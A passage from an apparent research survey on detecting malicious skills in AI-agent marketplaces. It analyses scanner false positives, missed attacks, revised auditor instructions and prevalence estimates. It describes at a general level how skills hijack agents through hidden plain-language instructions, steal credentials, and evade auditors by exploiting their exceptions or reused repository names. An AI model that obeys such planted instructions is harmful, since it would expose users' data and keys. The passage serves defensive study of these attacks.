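| Li, Ying and colleagues, MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% | 6.1% |

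Even after watching the skills run, an auditor with these error rates would be wrong about at least 15 of every 16 skills it flagged.

### Running a whole marketplace

Sandbox runs are also slow and expensive. On a sample of 200 skills, Li, Ying and colleagues' system took an average of 119 seconds per skill and sent about 188,000 tokens to its language model. Skill-vetter, which reads skills without running them, took about 20 seconds and used between 3,100 and 3,400 tokens. At 119 seconds each, testing 100,000 skills one at a time would take 138 days. A hub can run many sandboxes in parallel, but it must still pay for nearly 19 billion tokens, and pay again when authors update their skills.

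The sandbox would make more sense as a second scanner, running only the skills that a faster one has flagged. It could test the 6,439 skills that skill-vetter flagged in the earlier example in about 214 hours of machine time. If it performed as it did on the two benchmarks, 290 to 400 skills would remain flagged, and 35% to 49% of those flags would be correct. A person could review those skills in 72 to 101 hours, compared with about 1,600 hours for all 6,439. The extra step would miss six to eight of the 149 malicious skills that skill-vetter had caught.

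Those figures are optimistic, as they would be for any second scanner. Many of the benign skills that skill-vetter flags do read credentials, run downloaded installers or delete files, and a sandbox will record those actions.

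## Error analysis: why benign skills are flagged

An auditor can describe a skill's behaviour correctly and still be wrong to flag it. To see how such errors arise, Yang and colleagues read the findings that led the auditors in their tests to block benign skills, and sorted 2,790 of those findings by root cause.

A finding is a single item in an auditor's report, so one skill can account for several. The auditors made 1,445 wrong blocks, counting a skill again each time another auditor or model blocked it. From each block, the researchers took up to three of the most severe findings that had contributed to it. Skill-vetter doesn't link its warnings to its verdict, so for its blocks they picked up to three findings at random. They dropped 42 findings about a skill's source or reputation, which the test collections don't include, and 22 that fit no category.

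| Cause | Findings | Share | What the auditor inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local data | 1,016 | 36% | The skill is stealing data |
| Code that could be exploitable | 522 | 19% | An attacker can control the code |
| Mismatch with declared scope | 345 | 12% | The author is hiding something |
| Instruction-like wording | 284 | 10% | The text is trying to hijack the agent |
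| Installers and remote code | 261 | 9% | The skill is delivering malware |
| Content the auditor couldn't inspect | 175 | 6% | The unread part is harmful |
| Other | 187 | 7% | – |

The share of findings in each category would change with a different set of auditors. Credential access accounts for 51% of the findings from skillscan-security but 18% of those from AI-Infra-Guard, where exploitable code accounts for 52%. Skill-vetter supplied a quarter of all findings, and most of its incorrect blocks came from runs with GPT-5.4.

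### What the auditors inferred

One auditor blocked Clawcall, the phone-call skill, for sending its API key to the service that issued it, misclassifying a login as theft. Ordinary interactions with a service make up 47% of the credential findings. Another 39% concern local data handling, such as a skill reading its own configuration file. In the remaining 14%, the auditor flagged a description, a placeholder or a stray keyword.

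To tell whether a skill is using a key to log in or stealing it, an auditor has to know who receives the key, and many tools don't check. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that traces data through a skill's code. It records the kind of data sent and the kind of route, but not the destination, so it can't distinguish a call to the skill's own service from a call to any other server. Rules that fire whenever a package both reads an environment variable and makes a network call also ignore the destination. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, traced 28 of the 34 critical findings on their own library to three such rules.

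Shell commands, network requests and database queries are dangerous if an outsider can choose their input. Auditors often flagged them without checking for this. In 54% of the exploitable-code findings, the input came only from the user, from local files or from values fixed in the code. In another 45%, the auditor misclassified harmless material. For example, skillscan-security flagged a JavaScript function declaration as dynamic code execution.

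Only 1% of these findings, about five, involved input that an attacker could control, and even those pointed to an honest author's mistake. The figure is low partly because Yang and colleagues had already removed skills they judged risky. On a real hub, more of these flags would identify real weaknesses, but a weakness isn't evidence of malice. *MaliciousSkillBench* labels a skill "vulnerable" rather than "malicious" if it has a weakness but there is too little evidence of intent. It labels ambiguous signals, including many scanner findings, "uncertain". Of its 182,699 source records, 29,840 are uncertain and 8,779 malicious.

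The auditor's scope-mismatch findings are often factually correct. In 43% of them, the skill did overstate its functions, ask for unnecessarily broad permissions or otherwise differ from its declared scope. In another 18%, it had no explicit permission declaration. These problems don't establish malice, because honest developers often write poor documentation. Wu and colleagues compared declared with actual capabilities in 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found at least one discrepancy in 80.0% of them, so an auditor that quarantined skills for any discrepancy would hold most of the registry.

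The kind of discrepancy may be more informative. Wu and colleagues' classifier attributed 81.1% of the discrepancies it labelled to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. For undeclared capabilities, the adversarial share was 10% for file access, 56% for credentials and 96% for instructions that try to control the agent. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the classifier based intent partly on the type of capability, and the human check of the study's data didn't cover the intent labels.

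In the other 39% of scope findings, the alleged mismatch was wrong or poorly supported. For example, Skill-scanner reported that a skill used the Bash shell without declaring it, although the header listed `Bash(python3:*)`. The rule matched only the exact word "Bash", not the longer form.

Commands are weak evidence of hijacking because a skill consists largely of commands. One benign skill contained an instruction not to ask the user's permission before starting phase 3. An auditor took this as an attempt to bypass the user's approval, but it only let a multi-step job continue without a pause. In 45% of the findings on wording, the flagged instruction similarly served the skill's task. Another 40% were triggered by harmless uses of words such as "system" or "policy". The remaining 15% concerned skills that follow instructions in outside text, such as comments on a code change. An attacker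 could abuse these skills, but that vulnerability doesn't show that their authors are malicious.

SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, because someone could compromise the download source, a risk that applies to almost any installer. Whether an installer is harmful depends on the file it fetches, which usually isn't in the skill. *MalSkills* reports this problem among the 220 flagged skills that its reviewers didn't confirm as malicious. Many were benign but ran remote installers or logged in to remote servers, and judging them often required inspecting the downloaded program. Quarantine suits these cases better than a block because a reviewer can fetch the file and inspect it.

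Of the findings about content that scanners couldn't inspect, 95% came from skill-vetter and skill-scanner. Skill-vetter flagged missing or inaccessible code. Skill-scanner has a rule that reports insufficient coverage as a HIGH finding, which is enough to block the skill. An incomplete scan barely changes the probability that a skill is malicious. It can justify another scan or a short hold, but it isn't evidence against the author.

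One of the smaller causes was missing product safeguards. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill called vibetrader because it lacked risk warnings and didn't ask for confirmation before live trades. Requiring these safeguards may be sensible, but their absence is weak evidence of theft. SkillSpector also often dropped version numbers when it looked up a skill's dependencies in a vulnerability database, so it reported vulnerabilities that didn't apply.

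### Misreading and misjudging

Based on the researchers' percentages, roughly 640 of the 2,790 findings (23%) reported something that wasn't there or that the evidence didn't support. These errors included keyword collisions, misread code and imaginary mismatches. Better parsing could remove many of them without any judgement about intent.

Liu and colleagues found similar mistakes when they reviewed skill-scanner's false positives by hand. The scanner reported Python's `re.compile()`, which prepares a text-search pattern, as code injection because its rule matched any call to a function named `compile()`. It also treated made-up keys in test files as leaked credentials and routine clean-up commands as destructive. Yang, Fu and colleagues attribute the false positives of two rule-based scanners to security vocabulary in harmless documentation.

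Most of the other findings are harder to fix because the auditor correctly identified an upload, login or installer but misinterpreted it.

### Purpose, recipient and consent

Privacy researchers have a theory for this kind of problem called contextual integrity, which holds that whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. *AirGapAgent* (2024) applies it to assistants that share a user's data with third parties. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) lists five elements of a transfer: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent. If one element changes, the transfer needs a fresh judgement.

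Consider a skill that uploads a user's sales file. The same few lines of code could serve any of the cases below.

| | Legitimate upload | Hostile upload | What the skill's files show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The user wants an online backup | The user wants column averages | The purpose the author claims |
| Recipient | The user's own storage account | A stranger's server | Often an address, but not who controls it |
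| Consent | The user agreed to the upload | The user doesn't know about it | Whether the skill asks, but not what the user says |

A fixed rule that matches the upload alone can't distinguish the cases in the two columns. A language-model reviewer can do better by comparing the upload with the skill's stated purpose. When *MalSkills* removed the language model's reasoning step from its detector, the FPR rose from 5% to 49%. The reduced detector's F1 score implies that recall also fell, from 92% to about 82%, so the reasoning step had reduced both false positives and missed malicious skills.

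Attackers write the descriptions of their own skills, so they can call a skill that steals data a backup tool. Most of the remaining errors Ou and colleagues found on skills from real hubs were missed malicious skills whose sensitive behaviour could seem consistent with their declared function. Their detector, SKILLLITE, partly guards against this. For the most serious risks, the skill's general purpose isn't enough to clear a finding, and the model must find specific evidence that the behaviour is harmless.

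### Why raising a rule's severity does not help

Some attacks get through because the rule that matches them has too low a severity to block them. Raising the severity would stop these attacks but would also block benign skills, as the skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access shows.

The rule has MEDIUM severity, so a match doesn't block a skill by itself. It matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones. At those rates, on a hub with 160 malicious skills among 100,000, it would match about 77 malicious skills and 29,250 benign ones, or about 380 benign skills for each malicious one. If every match led to quarantine, reviewing the quarantined benign skills at 15 minutes each would take about 7,300 hours.

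Severity determines what happens after a match, not which skills match. Yang and colleagues found a similar overlap in other scanners, where the findings that most often did not lead to a block also appeared in many benign skills. To separate benign skills from malicious ones, the rule would need more information, such as whether the address belongs to the service named in the description.

### Threats recognised but not blocked

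Yang and colleagues also traced the stage at which auditors went wrong on each malicious skill they let through. Most misses by auditors that use only rules came from a failure to recognise the attack, while misses by auditors that use a language model usually had a different cause.

The next table combines the results for all three models, so the same row can include a skill up to three times. It leaves out misses that the researchers attributed to wrong labels.

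| Auditor with a language model | Misses | Attack not recognised | Graded too low | Dismissed or filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 185 | 66 | 119 | – |
| SkillSpector | 446 | 134 | 203 | 109 |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 16 | – | 151 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 47 | 28 | 324 |

Failures after recognition account for 64% of skill-scanner's misses, 90% of skill-vetter's, and 78% of misses across the four auditors. The overall share may be somewhat too high, because SkillSpector's rules may have been reacting to something other than the attack in the 109 skills in its last column. The rules alone would have blocked those skills, but the language-model stages let them through.

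In 39 of the 66 cases where skill-scanner failed to recognise an attack, the skill's instructions exceeded a size limit, so the model never received them.

Skill-vetter dismissed 92 of the 151 attacks for lack of code. In 20 cases it treated manipulation of the agent's answers as a quality problem, and in another 20 it saw no direct harm. In the last 19 it accepted the skill on condition that the user first repair it, which left the skill available in its harmful form.

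AI-Infra-Guard dismissed 90 attacks for lack of code and 65 for lack of direct harm. It classified another 120 as out of scope, for example as matters of content policy. In 29 cases, a finding from an earlier stage was missing from the final report without explanation.

Missing code therefore leads to errors in both directions, because auditors draw firm conclusions from incomplete evidence. They block benign skills because they can't see the implementation, and pass malicious ones because they see no code to object to.

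### Rewriting the reviewer's instructions

This analysis led to the revised instructions that made GPT-5.4 much less prone to false alarms. Yang and colleagues added two blocks of text to skill-vetter. The first addresses missed attacks. It tells the model not to excuse an attack it has identified on the grounds that the skill contains no code, the harm comes later, or the user could remove the dangerous part. It also tells the model to treat covert manipulation of answers as more than a quality issue.

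The second block, which follows the list of root causes, addresses false positives. Before classifying access to credentials as theft, the model has to find unauthorised access or disclosure and identify the recipient or purpose. Unverified dependencies and archives that the model couldn't open justify uncertainty rather than rejection. Broad permissions and incomplete descriptions don't justify rejection on their own.

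The full results cover three models and three collections. The samples from MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench each had 150 benign and 150 malicious skills, and the sample from SkillSafetyBench had 112 benign and 154 malicious skills. The table gives average counts over three runs, before and after the revision.

| Collection | Model | Benign skills blocked | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
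| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 10.7 → 6.3 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 22.7 → 19.7 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 5.7 → 6.3 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 8.7 → 7.3 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 52.3 → 32.3 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 103.0 → 65.3 |
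| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 109.3 → 114.3 |

False positives fell in eight of the nine settings and stayed the same in the ninth. Misses fell in six and rose in three. The F1 score improved in every setting except Qwen3.6 on SkillSafetyBench, where it dropped from 0.445 to 0.402.

That drop may be chance, since misses rose by 5 on average and individual runs with the old instructions already varied by about that much. The larger problem is that Qwen3.6 missed more than two thirds of the attacks in this collection with either version of the instructions. The size of DeepSeek-V4's improvement on this collection is also uncertain, because its misses under the new instructions had a standard deviation of 22 across the three runs.

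The researchers tested the two blocks only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed or whether the second alone would have increased misses. They also didn't test attacks written to exploit the new exceptions. One exception treats required installations from trusted public package repositories as benign, although such repositories can host malware too. An attacker who had read the instructions could design a skill to qualify for an exception.

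### Is the trade-off fixed?

If an auditor uses the same evidence but requires more of it to flag a skill, it generally produces fewer false positives but misses more malicious skills. Switching models often involves a similar tradeoff. In *MalSkills*, replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised recall from 92% to 95% but also raised the FPR from 5% to 24%. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead made both kinds of error more common, with recall at 70% and the FPR at 14%.

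Revising the instructions also made both less common, without a change of model. Most of GPT-5.4's original false positives on MalSkillBench had not helped it detect more malicious skills. If a hub had only loosened the threshold, it would probably have had fewer false alarms but also missed some malicious skills it had been catching.

Ou and colleagues' tests support this with a different method. On MalSkillBench, skill-vetter and SKILLLITE used the same small model and had nearly the same recall, 88.2% and 86.9%, but their FPRs were 51.1% and 5.1%. On a hub of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, SKILLLITE would flag about 46,000 fewer benign skills and miss two more malicious ones. The comparison somewhat favors SKILLLITE because it counts skill-vetter's warnings as flags, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

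More evidence doesn't always reduce false positives. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a structured comparison of each skill's declared and actual capabilities, and automatically flagged any skill that the comparison rated high-risk. Compared with the same model reading only the skill, recall rose from 69% to 93%, but false positives also rose from 3 to 11 of 502 benign skills. At 0.16% prevalence, precision would fall from about 16% to 6%. The change would still be worth making under the illustrative costs used earlier, because the hub would hold about 41 more benign skills for each extra malicious one caught, well below the limit of 330.

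So the trade-off isn't fixed, and auditors that block nearly half of all benign skills could improve a lot. But the rarity of malicious skills still limits how precise a better auditor can be. With the revised instructions and GPT-5.4's error rates on MalSkillBench, a flag multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 16 instead of 2. At 0.16% prevalence, that raises the share of flagged skills that are malicious only from 0.3% to 2.6%.

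## Measurements of whole marketplaces and follow-up of flagged skills

Researchers can count an auditor's mistakes on a test collection because its skills are labeled. Skills on real hubs are not, so after a scanner has run over a whole hub, someone has to read the flagged skills to learn how many were flagged correctly, and the unflagged ones to learn what the scanner missed. During 2026, several teams counted the flags on whole hubs, but fewer read the flagged skills and hardly anyone read the unflagged ones.

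### How much the scanners flag

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered the scan results that ClawHub and skills.sh were publishing in March 2026. They also scanned skills from both hubs with Cisco's skill-scanner and with their own reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | ClawHub skills flagged | skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | – |
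| GPT-5.3 reviewer | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| skill-scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |

Both added scanners flagged more on ClawHub, perhaps because 44% of its skills contained a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. But the share flagged depended much more on the scanner than on the hub. On skills.sh, the GPT-5.3 reviewer flagged seven times the share that Socket did.

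Flag rates on ClawHub were still high in a later crawl by Yang and colleagues. NVIDIA's SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 skills for which they obtained a report, and reported at least one finding rated LOW or above for 91.4%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard reported a finding rated HIGH or above for 28.0%.

False alarms on benign skills can't easily explain the 45.8%. In the team's own tests, SkillSpector wrongly blocked between 7% and 22% of benign skills, depending on the model. If nearly every skill on ClawHub were benign and the same error rates applied, SkillSpector would advise against at most 22% of them. ClawHub may run SkillSpector with another model or other settings, and many ClawHub skills are likely risky, a class the tests left out. If so, an FPR measured on benign skills understates how many honest authors a scanner would affect on a real hub.

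The share of ClawHub skills that VirusTotal flagged fell from 36.2% in March to 7.7% in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on May 31. The catalogue quadrupled in between, but the criteria for flagging may also have changed. In February, VirusTotal (2026) added a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which reads the whole skill and summarises whether it downloads code, accesses sensitive data or uses the network. Many legitimate skills do all of these things. Koc and colleagues, however, describe VirusTotal's contribution as the verdicts of antivirus engines and reputation services. If the March figure includes the language model's verdicts and the May figure doesn't, the two figures measure different things.

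### What three scanners agree on

ClawHub runs three scanners on each skill: VirusTotal, its own static rules and SkillSpector. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then reads their results together with information about the skill's origin and gives a final verdict. The verdict was clean for 61.9% of the 67,453 skills in the snapshot, suspicious for 37.8% and malicious for 0.3%. "Suspicious" means that a user should review the skill before trusting it, and it covers vague documentation and excessive permissions as well as doubtful intent.

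Of all the skills, 52.8% (35,600) were flagged by at least one of the three scanners. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 (0.69% of all skills) were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues treat this disagreement as their main result.

But this is partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills (32,856) than VirusTotal (5,225) or the static rules (4,434). Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the other two did, about 72% of the flagged skills would still have had only one flag. It actually flagged 63% of the skills VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those the static rules flagged, and it accounts for 91% of the single flags. The 81.9% figure therefore mostly reflects how often SkillSpector raises an advisory. The scanners agree slightly more than chance would predict. If they had flagged skills independently at these rates, about 167 skills would have received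 all three flags.

The scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal and the static rules search for known malware and risky patterns, whereas SkillSpector assesses how much an agent could do by following a skill's instructions with the permissions the skill requests. Its most common advisory is that a skill requests broader permissions than its task needs, which is a reason for caution but only weak evidence of theft.

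Some SkillSpector warnings are more informative than others. It warned of dangerous code execution in 5.2% of the skills with a suspicious verdict and 0.7% of the clean ones, a ratio of about 7. For data exfiltration, the shares were 3.9% and 2.9%. The exfiltration warning barely separates the two groups because harmless skills also trigger it, such as an email summariser that sends its summaries where the user asked.

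Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. Koc and colleagues see this as specialisation, but they also write that the other 192 skills have no SkillSpector result, which their method counts as no flag. If so, SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill for which it returned a result, and 14 in 206 doesn't measure its recall.

### Any scanner or all of them

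A hub with several scanners has to decide how many must flag a skill before the hub acts. The table uses the published counts to show what each rule would have done on ClawHub, with the final verdict as the reference. Where the counts don't give the exact number of malicious skills a rule would have held, the table gives the possible range. The review time assumes 15 minutes per skill, as before.

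| Hold a skill if it has a flag from | Skills held | Review time | Held, of the 206 with a malicious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scanner | 35,600 | 8,900 hours | 156 |
| At least two scanners | 6,447 | 1,612 hours | 20 to 34 |
| All three | 468 | 117 hours | 14 at most |
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 1,306 hours | 150 |

Quarantining every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would quarantine more than half of the hub and still miss 50 of the malicious skills. Requiring all three scanners to agree would raise the number of malicious skills missed to at least 192.

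Unanimous flags aren't reliable enough for automatic blocking. At most 14 of the 468 unanimously flagged skills (3%) have a malicious verdict, and for VirusTotal alone the share is 2.9%. Requiring unanimity would add almost nothing to precision and lose nearly all of the recall. This follows partly from the scanners' specialisation. Missing results also contribute, because a rule that needs three flags can't catch a skill that only two scanners examined.

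VirusTotal alone does remarkably well in the table, but the comparison favours it. GPT-5.5 received VirusTotal's result before giving its verdict, which accounts for some of their agreement.

Scanners agreed just as rarely on skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills that all five had examined. Of these skills, 31% were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 (0.12%) were flagged by all five.

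### Judging whole repositories

Most publishers keep their skills in a repository, a project folder on GitHub that often holds several. A hub might reasonably distrust a whole repository if one of its skills looks malicious. But the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of skills. For n benign skills and independent errors, it is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

At a false positive rate of 6.3%, a publisher with one benign skill has a 6.3% chance of a false alarm. With ten benign skills, the chance of at least one false alarm is 48%, and with fifty it is 96%.

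Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged 19.3% of the skills on skills.sh, but 45.9% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with heavily installed skills, the share was 61.4%. If every repository had the average of about 7.4 skills and flags were independent, the expected share across all repositories would be 79%. The measured 45.9% is lower, presumably because many repositories are small and because similar skills in one repository tend to pass or fail together.

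A hub that quarantined a publisher's entire output after a single flag would therefore penalise publishers mainly for having written a lot.

### Checking a skill against its surroundings

A flagged skill's repository can also provide evidence that the skill is legitimate. If a skill deletes cloud servers and belongs to a large, well-documented project for managing cloud servers, the deletion is probably legitimate. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this idea only on skills that skill-scanner had rated HIGH or CRITICAL and that their GPT-5.3 reviewer had also flagged. They drew 3,000 of these at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

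Each case received a score out of 100. A language model determined 70% of the score by comparing the skill with the repository's README and code, and by judging whether the repository looked malicious. The other 30% came from metadata such as the project's age, size, recent activity and popularity. The average score was 58.5, and only 121 cases (4.2%) scored below 40. The exercise cost about $24.

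The paper reports that only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious, and concludes that scanners that read skills in isolation greatly overestimate how many are malicious.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 15 suspicious cases come from a narrow criterion. A case stayed suspicious if the skill matched the repository's code and the repository itself looked suspicious without being a security tool. The criterion didn't require a low score, and these 15 repositories would average about 48, well above the bottom band. If someone added a skill to a genuine data-analysis project that summarised the user's CSV file but also uploaded it, the case would be cleared because the skill fits the project and the project is respectable. A skill unrelated to its repository wouldn't count among the 15 either, although more than a quarter of the cases showed little thematic match.

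The model also received very little of each repository, with up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. The malicious line in better-polymarket is around line 180 of its script, so such an excerpt could easily have left it out.

As a check, two researchers examined a random sample of 20 flagged repositories. Two had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This is encouraging, but if 5% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still include no malicious ones about 40% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, 18 benign results can't rule out a rate of about 15%, or around 440 of the 2,887 cases. It is also unknown why two repositories disappeared. Their owners or GitHub may have removed them.

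### Borrowed and forged reputations

Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prepare for this kind of check by building a repository with harmless documentation and code around a malicious skill. Language models have made that easy, since they can generate a convincing README in minutes.

Attackers can also take over the address of an existing skill. The hubs skills.sh and SkillsDirectory link to GitHub repositories and fetch skills from there when users install them from the command line. If a publisher renames their GitHub account, the old address redirects to the new one, but under some conditions a stranger can register the abandoned name, recreate the repository and receive its visitors. The researchers found seven repositories open to this, with 121 skills pointing to them. The most popular of those skills had 2,032 downloads. An attacker would inherit the listing,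 including a download count that the previous owner earned and that users might take as a sign of trust. ClawHub stores its own copies of skills, which makes this attack much harder.

Popularity and age may be weak signals even without forgery. Repositories with flagged skills had metadata similar to that of 1,500 randomly selected others. Scanners also didn't concentrate their flags on obscure projects. They flagged 21.4% of skills from repositories with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, slightly more than the 19.3% they flagged overall. These results don't prove that malicious publishers look ordinary, because most of the flagged skills were probably benign.

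Knowing the publisher can still help. Of ClawHub's 206 malicious verdicts, 50 were based on origin, metadata and moderation history, with no flag from any scanner. But a trusted name is much stronger evidence of good intent than of safety. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku televisions that also accepted commands through Telegram. The skill had no clear limit on who could send those commands, and its documentation barely mentioned the feature. ClawHub labelled it suspicious. Koc and colleagues regard the skill as genuine, so this report classes it as risky.

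Links between publishers may be a more useful signal than any one publisher's reputation. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, found 19 malicious skills in five clusters. Within each cluster, the publishers appeared unrelated, but their skills led to the same live server. Attackers can avoid this by renting a new server for every skill, but that costs money and takes effort, while a new account name is nearly free.

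### Locate-and-Judge and 359 flagged skills

The clusters come from the most detailed follow-up of flagged skills so far. The team's detector, Locate-and-Judge, is based on the assumption that a model must pay attention to a malicious instruction in order to obey it. The detector runs the whole skill through a very small language model and measures how much attention the model gives each passage. It then passes the five passages that draw the most attention to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judges whether any of them is malicious.

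This cost an estimated $34 for 134,934 skills from three hubs. Because people would review every alarm, the team set the threshold high enough that the detector produced no false positives in calibration. For comparison, they had DeepSeek read each skill in full.

Two of the authors then independently reviewed 359 skills that one or both methods had flagged.

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
|---|---|
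| Hidden malicious: poses as an ordinary tool | 82 |
| Overtly malicious: the name or text declares it | 49 |
| Dual-use: security-testing or attack tools not aimed at the user | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The hidden malicious skills included a "secure backup" that uploaded private keys and a stock-analysis tool that sent all its requests through a server the attacker controlled. Many false alarms were skills about security that contained material such as malware warnings or test files with fake passwords.

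Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, based on 131 malicious skills and 27 false alarms. This figure excludes dual-use and disputed skills, which make up 56% of the skills reviewed. The precision varies widely depending on how those skills are counted.

| Dual-use skills | Disputed skills | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | 83% |
| Malicious | Left out | 89% |
| Not malicious | Left out | 55% |
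| Not malicious | Not malicious | 36% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 92% |

The fairest figure for the decided cases is probably 55%, because a password-cracking tool that does what its description promises isn't an attack on the person who installs it. Some of the overt group are also doubtful, because the researchers suspect that people uploaded skills with words like "stealer" in the title for testing.

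Even 36% precision is far better than the 2.3% calculated earlier for a good scanner at a low prevalence, because the threshold was strict. The authors call the 359 flagged skills a sample in one place and the total in another. If they are the total, the two methods together flagged only 0.27% of all skills, and their combined FPR can't have been much above 0.17%. That is close to the 0.15% at which half of a scanner's flags would be correct at a prevalence of 0.16%.

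The price is missed attacks. In a laboratory test, Locate-and-Judge caught 11 of 21 malicious skills at the same threshold. Nobody knows how many it missed on the hubs, but the overlap between the two methods gives a rough idea. Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, full reading found 81, and 59 were on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way:

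total ≈ 109 × 81 ÷ 59 ≈ 150

On this estimate, both methods missed about 19 skills. But the formula assumes that the methods miss skills independently, and DeepSeek made the final judgement for both. If it misjudges a skill under one method, it will often do so under the other, so the estimate of 150 is probably too low. The laboratory result suggests a figure closer to double the number found.

The team also reports that of 65 malicious skills from the reviewed set, Locate-and-Judge caught 62, SkillSpector 13 and skill-scanner 10. This comparison unfairly favors Locate-and-Judge because the reviewed set included only skills that it or its own judging model had flagged. Attacks that only the other scanners would have flagged were therefore excluded.

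### When reviewers disagree about the same skills

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in early February 2026, during the ClawHavoc campaign. Their scanner found a critical issue in 534 (13.4%), and they confirmed 76 as malicious by hand. All 76 had triggered the rule for malicious code, so at least 14% of the critical flags were correct. The true share may be much higher, since they didn't review every flag. Koi's audit in the same week put the malicious share of ClawHub at 12%, compared with Snyk's 1.9%. The hub can't have changed that much in a few days. Nearly all of Koi's cases came from one campaign, and similar skills can be confirmed quickly as a group.

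Snyk's report also gives its critical detectors a recall of 90% to 100% on the confirmed skills. But the team found those skills by reviewing what the detectors had flagged, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

Liu and colleagues put more work into each label. They used static rules and a language model to select 4,287 candidates, ran them in a sandbox, and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. Even so, Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of the 157 malicious labels. They judged 34 of the other skills benign and 28 suspicious or risky.

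Liu and colleagues first looked for observable behaviour, such as running code from the internet or having undocumented functions, and then for signs of deliberate abuse. Yang and colleagues started from the skill author's intent. A skill that quietly sends usage statistics to its author could plausibly count as malicious under one approach and risky under the other.

After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries removed every one. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent validation of their labels, because registry operators can see user reports and an author's history. The later review makes that hard to accept, because if it is right, the registries removed 34 benign skills on the strength of a report from security researchers. Operators who receive such a report have an obvious reason to remove the skills before checking them, since leaving real malware online would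 be far more embarrassing than removing a harmless tool. The removals therefore show little more than that the operators trusted the researchers.

Yang and colleagues also revised labels in MalSkillBench. Its collection of real malicious skills had 703 entries, but only 193 remained after they removed duplicates, and they upheld the malicious label for 148 of those. Together, the two collections had 350 distinct skills labeled malicious. They upheld the label for 243 (69%) and judged 53 (15%) benign.

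### What the prevalence figures can bear

The available estimates of how common malicious skills are differ by a factor of almost 200.

| Source | Skills examined | Called malicious | Share | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, as relabelled | 98,380 | 95 | 0.10% | Later reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Two reviewers, flagged skills only |
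| Liu and colleagues, original | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Sandbox runs, then two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | A language model |
| ESET | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.33% | The company's analysis |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Manual review of some flags |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | VirusTotal's analysis |

Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the figures from ESET, a security company. ESET called another 25,000 skills, or 2.8%, suspicious, while ClawHub's verdicts in the same half-year put 37.8% in a category also called suspicious. Because these shares differ so much, the close match between the two malicious shares, 0.31% and 0.33%, only weakly confirms either figure.

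The October count appears in a follow-up article on the same blog page as VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026). Its 18.5% is the share among skills submitted to VirusTotal, and people tend to submit files they already suspect, so the figure is weak evidence about a hub's whole catalogue.

It is more useful as a description of what malicious skills look like. Of those it covers, 62% contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain language. Just 90 of the 6,637 (1.4%) hid the instruction from a human reader, by putting it after hundreds of blank lines, in a comment that web pages don't display, or in invisible characters. Hidden text is easy to check for but has very low recall as a signal. Some of the 90 were demonstrations, including one that only makes the agent open the Calculator app but that VirusTotal still counts as malicious.

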